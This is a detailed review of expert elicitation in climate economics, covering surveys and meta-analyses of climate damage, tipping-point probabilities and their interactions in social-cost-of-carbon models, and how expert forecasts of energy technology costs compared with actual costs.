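Howard and Sylvan (2021), in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 738 took part (34%). Many skipped the numerical questions, which received between 212 and 342 answers each (10% to 16% of those invited). These questions asked for the loss of GDP at several combinations of temperature and date. For 3°C of warming in 2075, the median estimate was 5% and the mean 8.5%. The median was 6% for 3°C in 2050 and 4% for 3°C in 2100, which suggests that respondents expected people to adapt better to slower warming.

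Howard and Sylvan's 2015 survey, with 365 participants out of 1,103 (33%), gave a median damage estimate of 5% and a mean of 9.2%. Putting its damage estimates and discount rates into DICE raised the SCC more than tenfold. Neither survey can test the gap between disciplines, since both covered only economists. But the 2015 median of 5% is well above the 1.5% average for the group made up mainly of economists in Nordhaus's 1994 survey.

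The 2021 means exclude answers below the 5th percentile and above the 95th. In 2015, Howard and Sylvan trimmed only at the 99th percentile. With that cutoff, the 2021 answers for 1.2°C of warming in 2025 would have ranged from a gain of 2% to a loss of 45%. A 45% loss only four years after the survey would have meant an economic collapse, so some respondents probably misread the question or answered carelessly. It is hard to know how many of the large answers for 2075 came from similar mistakes.

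Howard and Sylvan prefer the median because the survey answers are so skewed, though they note that the mean usually minimises forecast error. A modeller calculating the social cost of carbon needs expected damage, which favours the mean, but careless answers distort the mean more than they do the median.

### Three choices in fitting a curve

A meta-analysis of damages starts with pairs of numbers, each a temperature and a published estimate of the loss at that temperature. The simplest method fits a quadratic curve through zero:

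D = aT²

Here D is the loss as a percentage of output and T is the warming in °C. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the value of a that minimises the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the estimates:

a = sum of (T² × D) / sum of T⁴

Suppose there are five estimates of the loss at 3°C. Three come from one modeller, all 2% and all based on the same calculation, and two other teams have found 6% and 8%. The analyst might doubt the method behind the 8% estimate and give it half weight, and might find a sixth study that estimates a 10% loss at 6°C. The table shows these changes made one after another.

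| Treatment of the estimates | Fitted loss at 3°C |
|---|---|
| All five count equally | 4.0% |
| The modeller's three estimates count as one | 5.3% |
| The 8% estimate also gets half weight | 4.8% |
| The analyst adds the estimate for 6°C and fits a quadratic | 2.8% |
| The same data with a straight line | 4.9% |

Counting the repeated estimates separately lowers the estimated loss and makes it look more certain. The standard error of the mean is 1.3 percentage points with five estimates and 1.8 with three, although the two data sets contain the same information.

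The fall to 2.8% comes from the T⁴ in the formula. An estimate at 6°C has 16 times the influence of one at 3°C, so a single study of extreme warming can determine the loss at moderate warming. The data may also do little to constrain the curve at high temperatures. Cai describes Weitzman's proposal to add a high-exponent term to the DICE damage function, so that the world loses half its output at 6°C. The term adds less than one percentage point to the loss at 3°C, where most of the estimates are.

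### From Tol's curve to Howard and Sterner's

A well-known early curve, which Richard Tol fitted in 2009 to 14 estimates of warming's economic effects, showed moderate warming benefiting the world economy. He published a correction in 2014 because two estimates in his table had lost their minus signs, which turned losses into gains. One of these errors had also affected the curve. The journal made further corrections in 2015. Tol's updated curve depended heavily on its only estimate for high temperatures.

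Even with corrected data, the studies are not independent. Of the 13 studies in Nordhaus's 2013 meta-analysis, five were his own and four came from the two other leading modellers. Many estimates also update or reuse earlier ones. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, argued that this duplication, data errors and differences in what the studies covered had biased earlier results. They removed duplicates and used standard errors that allow for correlation between estimates from the same model. They also added regression terms for whether a study counted catastrophes, harms without a market price and effects on productivity.

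Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, handled duplication by giving less weight to older studies, republished estimates and methods they considered uninformative. They added 25% for damage that the studies leave out. They estimated damage of 2.0% at 3°C, with an error of plus or minus 2.2 points. *Between Two Worlds* (2022), an RFF working paper, points out that Nordhaus used both of these 2017 damage functions in his Nobel Prize paper, although the two have very different implications for policy.

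Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, expanded their sample from 26 estimates to 105, drawn from 38 studies. They compared their results with those that Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024 for the latest version of DICE.

| Loss of GDP at 3°C | Without catastrophes | With catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017 | 2.0% | – |
| Howard and Sterner, 2017 | 7% to 8% | 9% to 10% |
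| Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024 | 1.6% to 2.1% | 3.1% (9.0% in an alternative version) |
| Howard and Sterner, 2026 | 3.2% to 9.2% | 12.5% to 18.5% |

When Howard and Sterner replicated Barrage and Nordhaus's analysis, they concluded that it was critical to control for what each study covers. Without such controls, a damage curve averages studies that include catastrophes with studies that ignore them. Its estimates then include part of the catastrophic damage, and how much depends on the mix of published studies.

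Tol has also continued to update his curve. In *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, published in 2024, he used more estimates than Howard and Sterner had in 2017 and no longer found a net benefit from moderate warming. He also separated estimates of the effect of a changed climate from estimates based on year-to-year weather, whereas Howard and Sterner combine the two. People can adapt to a lasting change in ways they cannot adapt to one hot year, so the separation seems sensible, though it leaves fewer studies for each curve.

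### How a standard error becomes a distribution

EPA used a version of Howard and Sterner's 2017 regression that leaves out catastrophes but keeps estimates for warming above 4°C, which their preferred curve excludes. Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation usually draws the coefficient from a normal distribution whose mean is the estimate and whose standard deviation is the standard error.

The 2026 regression shows what this includes and what it leaves out:

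D = 0.622 × T^1.5 + 1.775 × C × T^1.5 + 1.997 × G × T

C is 1 for estimates that include catastrophes and 0 for the rest. G is 1 for estimates in which warming slows economic growth, rather than only reducing output in a given year. When both are 0, the loss at 3°C is 0.622 × 5.20 = 3.2%. The coefficient of 0.622 has a standard error of 0.265, which gives the loss a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points and a 90% range from 1.0% to 5.5%.

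Setting G to 1 raises the central estimate to 9.2%, far outside that range. Giving even odds to the versions with and without growth effects adds a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from that choice alone, more than twice the 1.4 from the standard error. A simulation that draws only the first coefficient omits this disagreement. The other two coefficients are much less certain than the first. The one for catastrophes has a standard error of 1.858, larger than the coefficient itself.

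The standard error is also calculated as if disagreement between studies were noise that averages out. Howard and Sterner's regression divides the variation among estimates into measurement error and real differences between studies, and it put the real differences at zero. This is probably because their preferred weights assume that measurement error at 3°C has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which is large enough to account for almost any disagreement. But when Howard and Sterner let the damage curve differ between methods, surveys and studies of year-to-year weather gave significantly higher losses than the other methods.

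A better approach would be to draw a method first and then a coefficient from that method's own regression, which amounts to a linear pool of the methods. The analyst would still have to choose the probability of drawing each method. Howard and Sterner took a step in this direction by weighting the growth term at 60%, a figure from a 2024 study of published estimates of the social cost of carbon, and the term for tipping points or catastrophes at 62%. With these weights, the loss at 3°C was 7.1% using a separate published estimate of damage from tipping points, and 12.6% using their own term for catastrophes.

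### One retracted study

In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19% of its income by mid-century. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that its results were sensitive to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 and that it understated its uncertainty.

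The paper was one of the 38 studies in Howard and Sterner's regression. When they replaced it with a 2025 reanalysis by Bearpark and colleagues, the growth coefficient fell from 1.997 to 1.045, and the loss at 3°C with growth effects fell from 9.2% to 6.3%. Three other ways of replacing the paper gave losses between 6.3% and 7.4%. The coefficient without growth or catastrophes barely changed, from 0.622 to 0.614.

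A problem with one country's data for five years thus accounted for almost a third of a global estimate. The growth coefficient's standard error of 1.13 was large enough to allow for a change of this size, so a modeller who used the whole distribution would have been less affected than one who used only the central figure. Neither would have known from the regression output that the coefficient relied so heavily on one paper. Howard and Sterner found this by dropping studies one at a time, a simple test that modellers could ask for before adopting any fitted curve.

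### Whether the agreement is independent

The 2021 survey's median of 5% and mean of 8.5% both fall within Howard and Sterner's latest range excluding catastrophes, and both are well above Nordhaus and Moffat's 2.0%. Surveys and meta-analyses also roughly agree on how steeply damage rises with temperature. Roughgarden and Schneider found that the average estimates from Nordhaus's interviews rise with temperature to the power of 1.53, and Howard and Sterner's preferred exponent is 1.5. The 2021 survey's medians of 5% at 3°C and 10% at 5°C imply an exponent of about 1.4. All three exponents are lower than the 2 used in DICE.

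This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meta-analyses include surveys among their data. Nordhaus's interviews entered Tol's early curve twice, once directly and once through a later study by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which took its figure for catastrophic damage from them. Howard and Sterner's 2017 data included Howard's own survey of economists. The studies in the meta-analyses also influenced the surveys, since the economists who responded had written or read many of them. A modeller who averages a survey with a meta-analysis therefore counts some of the evidence twice.

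The surveys probably add some information. In 2021, 52% of the economists said that extreme weather they attributed to warming had most changed their views on climate change over the previous five years, a larger share than chose any new research. Respondents can also allow for harms that no study has measured. But a damage estimate given as a single percentage doesn't show which harms they had in mind, so nobody can check whether they left some out or counted others twice. In 2017 the US National Academies advised against using surveys to set a whole damage function and recommended asking experts about specific effects that are hard to measure, such as the probability and impact of crossing a particular tipping point.

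## Climate tipping points: eliciting how risks depend on one another

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small amount of extra warming pushes a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, into a different state. One such shift can make another more or less likely, so modellers need to know how large each risk is and how the risks are linked. In 2005 and 2006, researchers asked climate scientists about both. Using the answers in an economic model raised the social cost of carbon almost eightfold, although the links between the events accounted for very little of the increase.

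### What a link changes

Suppose each of two events has a 10% chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the first event raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%.

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 81% | 85% |
| One event | 18% | 10% |
| Both events | 1% | 5% |

If each event costs 10% of output and the losses add up, the expected loss is 2% in both columns. The link between the events matters if people are averse to risk, or if two disasters at once do more than twice the harm of one. It also lowers the chance of at least one event from 19% to 15%, because the events tend to coincide. Experts who consider each event separately would give a probability of 10% for each, which fits either column. Similarly, separate averages for ρ and η do not show the correlation between them.

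### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, surveyed 52 experts with an interactive computer questionnaire. It covered five main events:

- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north
- the loss of most of the Greenland ice sheet
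- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions, in which the tropical Pacific is unusually warm

Ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, so the experts estimated the chance of triggering each event by 2200, meaning that the change would have begun or become inevitable by then. They gave estimates for warming since 2000 of less than 2°C, 2–4°C and more than 4°C.

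Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability, which Kriegler and colleagues interpret as betting prices. If a bet pays $1 when the Atlantic circulation collapses, an expert whose range is 0.1 to 0.6 would buy it for up to 10 cents and sell it for no less than 60 cents. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell. An expert whose range is 0 to 1 would refuse every bet, which amounts to complete ignorance.

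The ranges also reduce the bias that can arise when a questionnaire names a disaster and people give it some probability simply because they are now thinking about it. An expert can express concern through the upper figure and doubt through a lower figure of zero. The lower figure was zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. A third of all the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities.

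The experts then said whether learning that one event had been triggered would change their probability for another, and by what factor. Of the 20 ordered pairs of events, most respondents saw some effect in 12, and in seven of those most thought the second event would become more likely. For example, meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic circulation, whereas a collapse of the circulation would cool Greenland and slow its melting. To keep the task manageable, experts gave one range of factors for all levels of warming. This cannot be exactly right, since a factor that triples a probability of 20% would raise a probability of 50% above 100%.

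From these answers Kriegler and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. When they gave equal weight to the experts who knew most about each event, the bound was 36% for medium warming and 69% for high warming. They then let each expert's weight vary between zero and double, and chose the weights that gave the lowest result, which produced their headline figures of 16% and 56%. The upper bounds were close to 100%. *The odds of tipping* (2009), a summary by Kriegler's own institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gave the 16% as the scientists' estimate, a "one in six chance", without explaining that it was a minimum.

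### From a probability by 2200 to a yearly risk

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, put the five events into a version of DICE. Their model runs in yearly steps, so they had to convert each probability for the whole period into a yearly one. They used the formula

p = 1 − e^(−b(T − 1))

Here p is the chance of triggering the event in a given year, T is warming above pre-industrial levels in °C, and b is the event's hazard rate. The risk is zero up to 1°C and then grows with temperature. Over many years the exponents add up, so if S is the sum of T − 1 over all the years, the hazard rate that gives a total probability P is

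b = −ln(1 − P) / S

For the Atlantic circulation, the experts' average probability under medium warming was 22%. If warming stays at 3°C for 200 years, S is 400 and b is 0.00062, close to the published 0.00063. The yearly risk at 3°C is then about 0.13%. But the paper describes a path that reaches 3°C only in 2200, which makes S smaller, so the published rates give lower probabilities than the experts did.

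The formula also assumes that the risk does not depend on past outcomes, so a century at 2°C without a collapse would not change the model's estimate of the risk at 2°C. But if the real uncertainty is about where the threshold lies, such a century would be good evidence that the threshold is above 2°C.

The conversion also discarded the ranges. The average probabilities for medium warming were 22% for the Atlantic circulation, 52% for Greenland, 34% for West Antarctica, 48% for the Amazon and 19% for El Niño. If the events were independent, these averages would imply a 90% chance of at least one. Kriegler and colleagues had concluded only that the chance was at least 16%.

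The model treats interactions as multipliers on the hazard rates. Once Greenland has tipped, the hazard rate for the Atlantic circulation is 2.62 times as high, which at 3°C raises the chance of a collapse within a century from 12% to 28%. A shift in El Niño triples the Amazon's hazard rate, while a collapse of the Atlantic circulation cuts Greenland's by almost a quarter. Cai and colleagues took these multipliers from the average answers of the best-informed experts, even where the experts disagreed about the direction of the effect.

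### Where the eightfold increase came from

The survey had no questions about what the events would cost, so Cai and colleagues had to choose the damages themselves. They call this the most problematic part of their calibration.

| | Eventual loss of world GDP | Years until the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 15% | 50 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 10% | 1,500 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 5% | 500 |
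| Amazon rainforest | 5% | 50 |
| El Niño | 10% | 50 |

The SCC for 2010 rose from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2 (about $425 per tonne of carbon). Much of the increase came from a change in preferences. In DICE, η determines both how much the planner discounts for growth and how averse to risk the planner is. Cai and colleagues separated the two, lowering η to 0.67 for discounting and raising risk aversion to about 3.1. With growth of 2% a year, the lower η alone cuts the discount rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

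| Tipping points | η for discounting | Risk aversion | SCC per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.45 | 1.45 | $15 |
| No | 0.67 | 3.1 | $36 |
| Yes | 1.45 | 1.45 | $28 |
| Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | $104 |
| Yes | 0.67 | 3.1 | $116 |

With DICE's preference parameters, the tipping points raise the SCC by less than a factor of two. They raise it far more at the lower discount rate, because most of the damage comes late. Higher risk aversion adds only $12 to the SCC.

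The interactions raised the SCC from $109 to $116, or to $121 with the experts' most pessimistic multipliers. One reason the effect is small is that an interaction can do harm only after a first event, and the planner in this model cuts emissions so fast that the probability of two or more events by 2200 is about 5%. The interactions matter more in individual simulations. The SCC normally falls after an event, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. But when the Greenland ice sheet tips, the SCC jumps, because a collapse of the Atlantic circulation has become more likely and the planner can still try to avoid it.

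The assumed damages affected the SCC much more than the interactions did. When Cai and colleagues varied the damages and the time they take to develop, the SCC ranged from $50 to $166.

### An estimate built from published models

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) found 52 papers that modelled the economics of tipping points, of which 21 had a basis in physical science. They rebuilt the components for eight tipping points from this literature and combined them in a single integrated assessment model. Together, the tipping points raised the SCC for 2020 from $52 to $65 per tonne of CO2, or 24.5%. The increase averaged 42.8% over a wide range of assumptions, and the SCC at least doubled in about a tenth of runs.

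Part of the gap between this and Cai's eightfold increase comes from discounting. Dietz and colleagues used a conventional η of 1.5, so the fair comparison is with the rise from $15 to $28, or nearly 90%. The studies also cover different events. Most of Dietz's increase came from methane escaping from the seabed and from thawing permafrost, neither of which is among Cai's five events. The four events in both studies raised the SCC by only about 3% in Dietz's model.

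The remaining difference is how the events cause damage. In Dietz and colleagues' model, a weaker Atlantic circulation lowers the SCC by 1.4% because it cools parts of Europe that would otherwise suffer from warming. Cai and colleagues made the same event the most expensive of the five. In both models, the Amazon releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon. Cai and colleagues add a 5% loss of GDP, while Dietz and colleagues count only the extra warming, which raises the SCC by 0.1%.

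Neither treatment is satisfactory. Cai and colleagues guessed at harms that nobody had measured, and Dietz and colleagues in effect set many of them to zero, including lost biodiversity in the Amazon and changed rainfall around the Atlantic. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) agreed with critics that their numbers were "probable underestimates", so their 25% is best read as a cautious figure. A survey of what each event would cost would narrow the gap more than better probabilities would.

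Both studies found that interactions matter little on average. In Dietz's model, the eight tipping points together raise the SCC by 24.5%, and their separate effects add up to the same figure because the interactions that raise the SCC cancel those that lower it. But Dietz and colleagues took some of their interactions from Kriegler's survey, so the two results are not independent.

### Ice sheets and the worst outcomes

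Links between risks can affect the worst outcomes more than the average outcome. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought together 22 experts in two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. The experts gave percentiles for snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The researchers combined the answers, weighting the experts by performance.

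They also asked two questions about pairs of these processes. If one process turns out above its median, what is the chance that the other does too? If one exceeds its 95th percentile, what is the chance that the other exceeds its own? For independent processes, the answers are 50% and 5%.

The second question is necessary because its answer cannot be inferred from the answer to the first. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed the survey in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. If an expert answers 70% to the first question, the standard formula for linking two variables, based on the normal distribution, implies about 31% for the second. Another common formula also fits the 70% answer but implies 50%. Experts may well expect the stronger link in the extremes, for example if they think severe warming could destabilise several ice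 sheets at once.

Kurowicka and colleagues calculated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 if warming reached 5°C, with and without these links:

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59 cm | 59 cm |
| Median | 48 cm | 44 cm |
| 95th percentile | 148 cm | 165 cm |
| Level with a 1% chance of being exceeded | 200 cm | 260 cm |

Assuming independence leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the 95th percentile by 17 cm and the 99th by 60 cm. If damage rose in proportion to sea level, the links would not affect an SCC estimate, but they would still matter to the designer of a flood barrier. Kurowicka and colleagues put the chance of more than 2 m at 4.8% in the linked case, but this is hard to reconcile with their 95th percentile of 165 cm, and interpolating between their other figures gives about 3%.

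The choice of experts mattered about as much as the links. With equal weights and no links, the 95th percentile was 173 cm, higher than in the linked case with performance weights. Two experts held more than half of the performance weight, and their mean estimates were 43 cm and 79 cm.

### Few experts and changing evidence

Only 10 to 16 experts gave probabilities for each event in Kriegler's survey, and even fewer answered for some of the links between events. Participation was voluntary, so experts who worry about tipping points may have been more likely to take part.

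Questions about dependence are also difficult to answer consistently. In the ice-sheet survey, one expert gave a 70% chance that extreme melting and extreme ice flow in Greenland would coincide, but the closest model that Kurowicka and colleagues could fit to all of that expert's answers gave 47%. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of risks, so Bamber's panel considered links between ice sheets only for ice flow, and only for 5°C of warming in 2100. Bamber and colleagues then applied the same links to every other date and temperature.

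The physical evidence has changed since Kriegler's survey. Even before it was published, new findings on how firmly ice sheets rest on the seabed cast doubt on one link between Greenland and West Antarctica. Bamber and colleagues found that experts were less certain about the ice sheets than in a similar survey a few years earlier, partly because researchers had identified new ways for ice to collapse.

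A later review, *Updated assessment suggests >1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, gives more reason for concern at low levels of warming. It concludes that warming of 1.1°C above pre-industrial levels is already within the lower end of the uncertainty range for some thresholds. Several more tipping points could be triggered at 1.5–2°C, and many more are likely at 2–3°C. By contrast, Kriegler's most cautious lower bound on the probability of at least one event was zero for warming of up to 2°C since 2000, a limit more than 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels. According to the review's supplement, *Reassessment of climate tipping points*, the reviewers still chose their best estimates of the thresholds by "subjective expert judgment" after reading the literature.

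Newer physical models also treat the links between tipping elements as uncertain. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes a model of four linked tipping elements. Its developers ran it with 11,000 combinations of parameters for each temperature path, varying the thresholds and the strength and direction of the interactions. An economic model could use Kriegler's ranges in the same way, drawing a different set of multipliers for each run instead of fixing them at the experts' average.

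## Energy technology costs: forecasts that can be checked

Forecasts of energy costs can be checked much sooner than forecasts of income in 2300. Between 2007 and 2016, researchers in the United States and Europe asked experts what solar panels, nuclear power stations and other low-carbon technologies would cost in later years. By 2019, some of these forecasts could be compared with actual costs. Most costs had fallen further than the experts expected, and the experts' ranges often did not include the actual cost.

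### Thirteen surveys by three teams

*Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2015) combined 13 surveys by teams at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), Harvard and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute. About 115 experts completed 165 questionnaires or interviews between them. The surveys covered solar panels, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps CO2 from power stations and buries it. UMass and FEEM also surveyed experts on batteries for electric vehicles, but the combined data don't include those surveys.

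The teams wanted to know what public research money buys, so experts gave separate answers for low, middle and high research budgets. The teams had worked independently, and their questions differed in almost every respect, as the solar surveys show:

| | UMass | Harvard | FEEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | US, none from industry | US, all sectors | Mainly EU, all sectors |
| Forecast year | 2050 | 2030 | 2030 |
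| Form of answer | Probability of reaching given costs | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Measure of solar cost | Manufacturing cost per square metre, efficiency, lifetime | Cost and performance of each component | Cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh) |
| Lowest research budget per year | $25 million | $205 million | $171 million |
| Highest research budget per year | $140 million | $4,091 million | $342 million |

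### Putting the answers on one basis

Baker and colleagues converted all monetary amounts to a common currency and year, then chose one definition of cost for each technology. For nuclear power they used the construction cost per kilowatt, which all three teams had asked about. For solar they used the levelized cost of electricity, the price per kilowatt-hour that would just cover a plant's costs over its life, because FEEM's experts had given nothing more detailed.

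Turning component costs into a levelized cost takes several assumptions. For a solar module that costs $0.75 per watt, mounting, wiring and other equipment add $0.73 on UMass's assumptions, for a total of $1.48. Baker and colleagues assumed a 20-year life, a discount rate of 10% and output averaging 12% of the maximum, which gives 17 cents per kWh. The average equipment costs from Harvard's experts would raise that to 28 cents. In a sunnier place, where output averages 20% of the maximum, the 17 cents would fall to about 10. Most of the Harvard and UMass experts would have assumed more sun than Baker and colleagues, so the conversion made these experts look more pessimistic than they were.

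Baker and colleagues converted UMass's 2050 cost forecasts to 2030 by assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. For solar they used a rate of about 3%, which makes the 2030 cost 1.83 times the 2050 cost. For nuclear power they used only 0.2%, so the two costs differ by less than 5%. Because the method works backwards from 2050, a faster assumed decline would have raised the 2030 figure.

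The research budgets were the hardest to reconcile. FEEM's highest solar budget was smaller than Harvard's middle one. Baker and colleagues matched budgets by label, low with low and high with high, rather than by dollar amount. They suspected that experts respond to a doubling of the budget in much the same way whether it starts from $20 million or $200 million. If so, the surveys are little help in estimating the value of any particular sum.

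Baker and colleagues combined the answers in a linear pool, weighting the experts equally within each team and then weighting the teams equally. Many of the experts' curves barely overlapped, so at least some experts were overconfident. In most of the surveys, more than half of the pool's variance came from disagreement between experts. The teams also disagreed about where research would help most. UMass's experts expected the largest gains in nuclear power and the smallest in solar, while Harvard's expected the smallest gains in nuclear and FEEM's expected the largest in solar.

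### Which costs mattered in the models

Bosetti, Marangoni and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to Energy Technology Costs*, used the combined data in two global integrated assessment models, GCAM and WITCH, and one for the United States, MARKAL_US. They sampled 740 combinations of eight costs and efficiencies and ran each one without climate policy, with a moderate limit on emissions and with a strict one.

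Without climate policy, the cost of nuclear power affected emissions most in both global models, GCAM and WITCH. In MARKAL_US no single technology stood out, partly because the model already included US rules that require some renewable energy. When Bosetti and colleagues limited emissions, the cost of meeting the limit depended most on nuclear power in GCAM and on biofuels in WITCH. Each model's ranking stayed the same under stricter limits and different discount rates, so a researcher with only one model could easily have mistaken its ranking for a robust result.

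Nuclear power also ranks as important partly because Bosetti and colleagues deliberately sampled many low costs, which change the models' results most. The nuclear costs ranged from $385 to $5,728 per kilowatt, and about 60% of the draws were below $2,000. The FEEM and Harvard pools had put the cost in 2030 at around $5,000. The ranking shows what would matter if nuclear power became very cheap, which most of the experts did not expect.

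A model's structure can also override the experts' answers. In WITCH, wind and solar power never supplied more than 20% of electricity, even at the lowest solar costs, because the model limits how much variable power a grid can absorb. In GCAM, renewables could reach 60% by 2090. An expert who correctly forecast very cheap solar panels would therefore have had little effect on WITCH's results.

### Changing the experts without rerunning the model

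Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015), in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, asked which research budget would be best according to each team's experts. Three budget levels for each of five technologies make 243 possible portfolios, to be tested under four sets of beliefs, one from each team and one from the combined pool. Running GCAM for every case would have taken far too long.

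They ran the model for 1,000 combinations of costs and efficiencies and reweighted the results using importance sampling. Each run's weight was the product of eight ratios of new to old probability, one for each input. They used the same 1,000 runs for every team and every portfolio.

The best portfolio depended on which team's experts were used, and it didn't simply follow their optimism about each technology. Harvard's experts expected research to help CCS most, yet all the best portfolios based on their answers gave CCS the lowest budget. FEEM's experts expected the least progress in electricity from biomass, yet with high climate damage and a moderate emissions limit, it was the only technology to get more than the lowest budget. A cheaper technology adds little value if the economy has other good options, and the teams didn't ask the experts about those options.

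The reweighting made the results much less precise. In some cases well over half of the 1,000 runs received a weight of zero, because a team's experts had ruled out at least one of the run's eight input values. Even if a team's range covers 90% of the sampled values for each input, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the runs keep any weight. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis concluded that they should have sampled closer to the experts' own distributions instead of concentrating on low costs.

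Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the technologies' costs are independent. Cheap finance or a slump in construction costs would lower several of these costs at once, so the weights give such futures too little probability.

### What this implied for research budgets

In every survey, experts expected lower costs with larger budgets, and the gains per dollar almost always diminished. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people shown three rising budgets side by side are unlikely to say that the largest achieves nothing, and many of the experts worked in the fields whose funding they were judging.

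In the GCAM study, the best portfolios most often gave a technology the lowest available budget. The experts had not considered a budget of zero, so this could mean either that the first few million dollars are very productive or that research is hardly worth funding. The best budgets also depended on how the study treated disagreement between the teams. Planning for the most pessimistic team led to smaller budgets, while minimising the regret of having believed the wrong team led to larger ones.

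Even without climate policy, research was valuable if warming does a lot of damage, because better technology was the only thing holding emissions down. Research also made ambitious policy more attractive. The strict emissions limit was the better choice in 5% of cases with the lowest research budgets and in 43% with the highest. Both results assume that 3°C of warming reduces output by about 15%, a value the researchers picked because it made the choice between the two limits close.

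Anadon, Baker and Bosetti (2017), in *Integrating Uncertainty into Public Energy Research and Development Decisions*, reviewed this kind of work to find conclusions about research budgets that hold across surveys, models and decision rules. They saw well-chosen public research as a way to cut both energy costs and environmental harm, and hoped to guide European governments that had pledged to double their spending. The surveys give stronger support for increasing spending than for any particular way of dividing it, because the division differs from team to team. *Low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) continues to look for a division that works across all the teams' results.

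### Forecasts against outcomes

The solar forecasts, which experts made between 2008 and 2010, were the first to look too high. By 2013, Chinese factories were producing modules for about $0.75 per watt, or 17 to 28 cents per kWh on the common basis. The lower figure already matched the combined median forecast for 2030 under a low research budget.

Meng, Way and colleagues carried out the first systematic test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They found six energy technologies with both elicited forecasts and observed costs, and compared costs in 2019 with forecasts made at most ten years earlier. They also made statistical forecasts using only the data available at the time. These used either Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, or a version of Moore's law, under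 which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The experts' 90% ranges contained some of the 2019 costs, but the statistical ranges contained them much more often. The statistical medians were also closer to the actual costs for five of the six technologies. CMCC, a research centre linked to one of the researchers, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that both methods' medians were too high for five of the six.

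Six technologies over one decade make a small sample, and their costs did not fall independently. Meng and colleagues attribute the shared error to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. But broader evidence supports statistical forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six statistical forecasting rules on past data for 62 technologies, and Wright's law forecast best.

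In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 wind specialists, and they reported the results in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). Over the next five years, costs fell far more than the specialists had predicted. In a second survey in 2020, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the first survey had predicted. Part of this revision reflects the fall that had already happened. The 37% to 49% decline that experts predicted from the new starting point by 2050 is only about 1.5% to 2.2% a year.

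More recent checks have also found battery cost forecasts to be too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 published expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kWh of storage in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many of the projections used in energy models are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

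Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The method converts these ratings into a rate of cost decline, using the record of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The researchers already knew those costs when they designed the method, so it still needs testing on costs that were unknown at the time. It could be most useful for new technologies, which have too short a record for Wright's law.

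### How format and background shift the answers

Experts' forecasts also depend on where they work and how researchers survey them. In three surveys on nuclear power, public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts expected costs 32% higher. UMass left out industry experts, which may help explain why its panel was so hopeful about nuclear research. Among 65 solar experts in five surveys, forecasts did not differ in this way by employer, but those interviewed in person gave lower cost estimates for 2030 than those who answered online and, by some measures, wider ranges.

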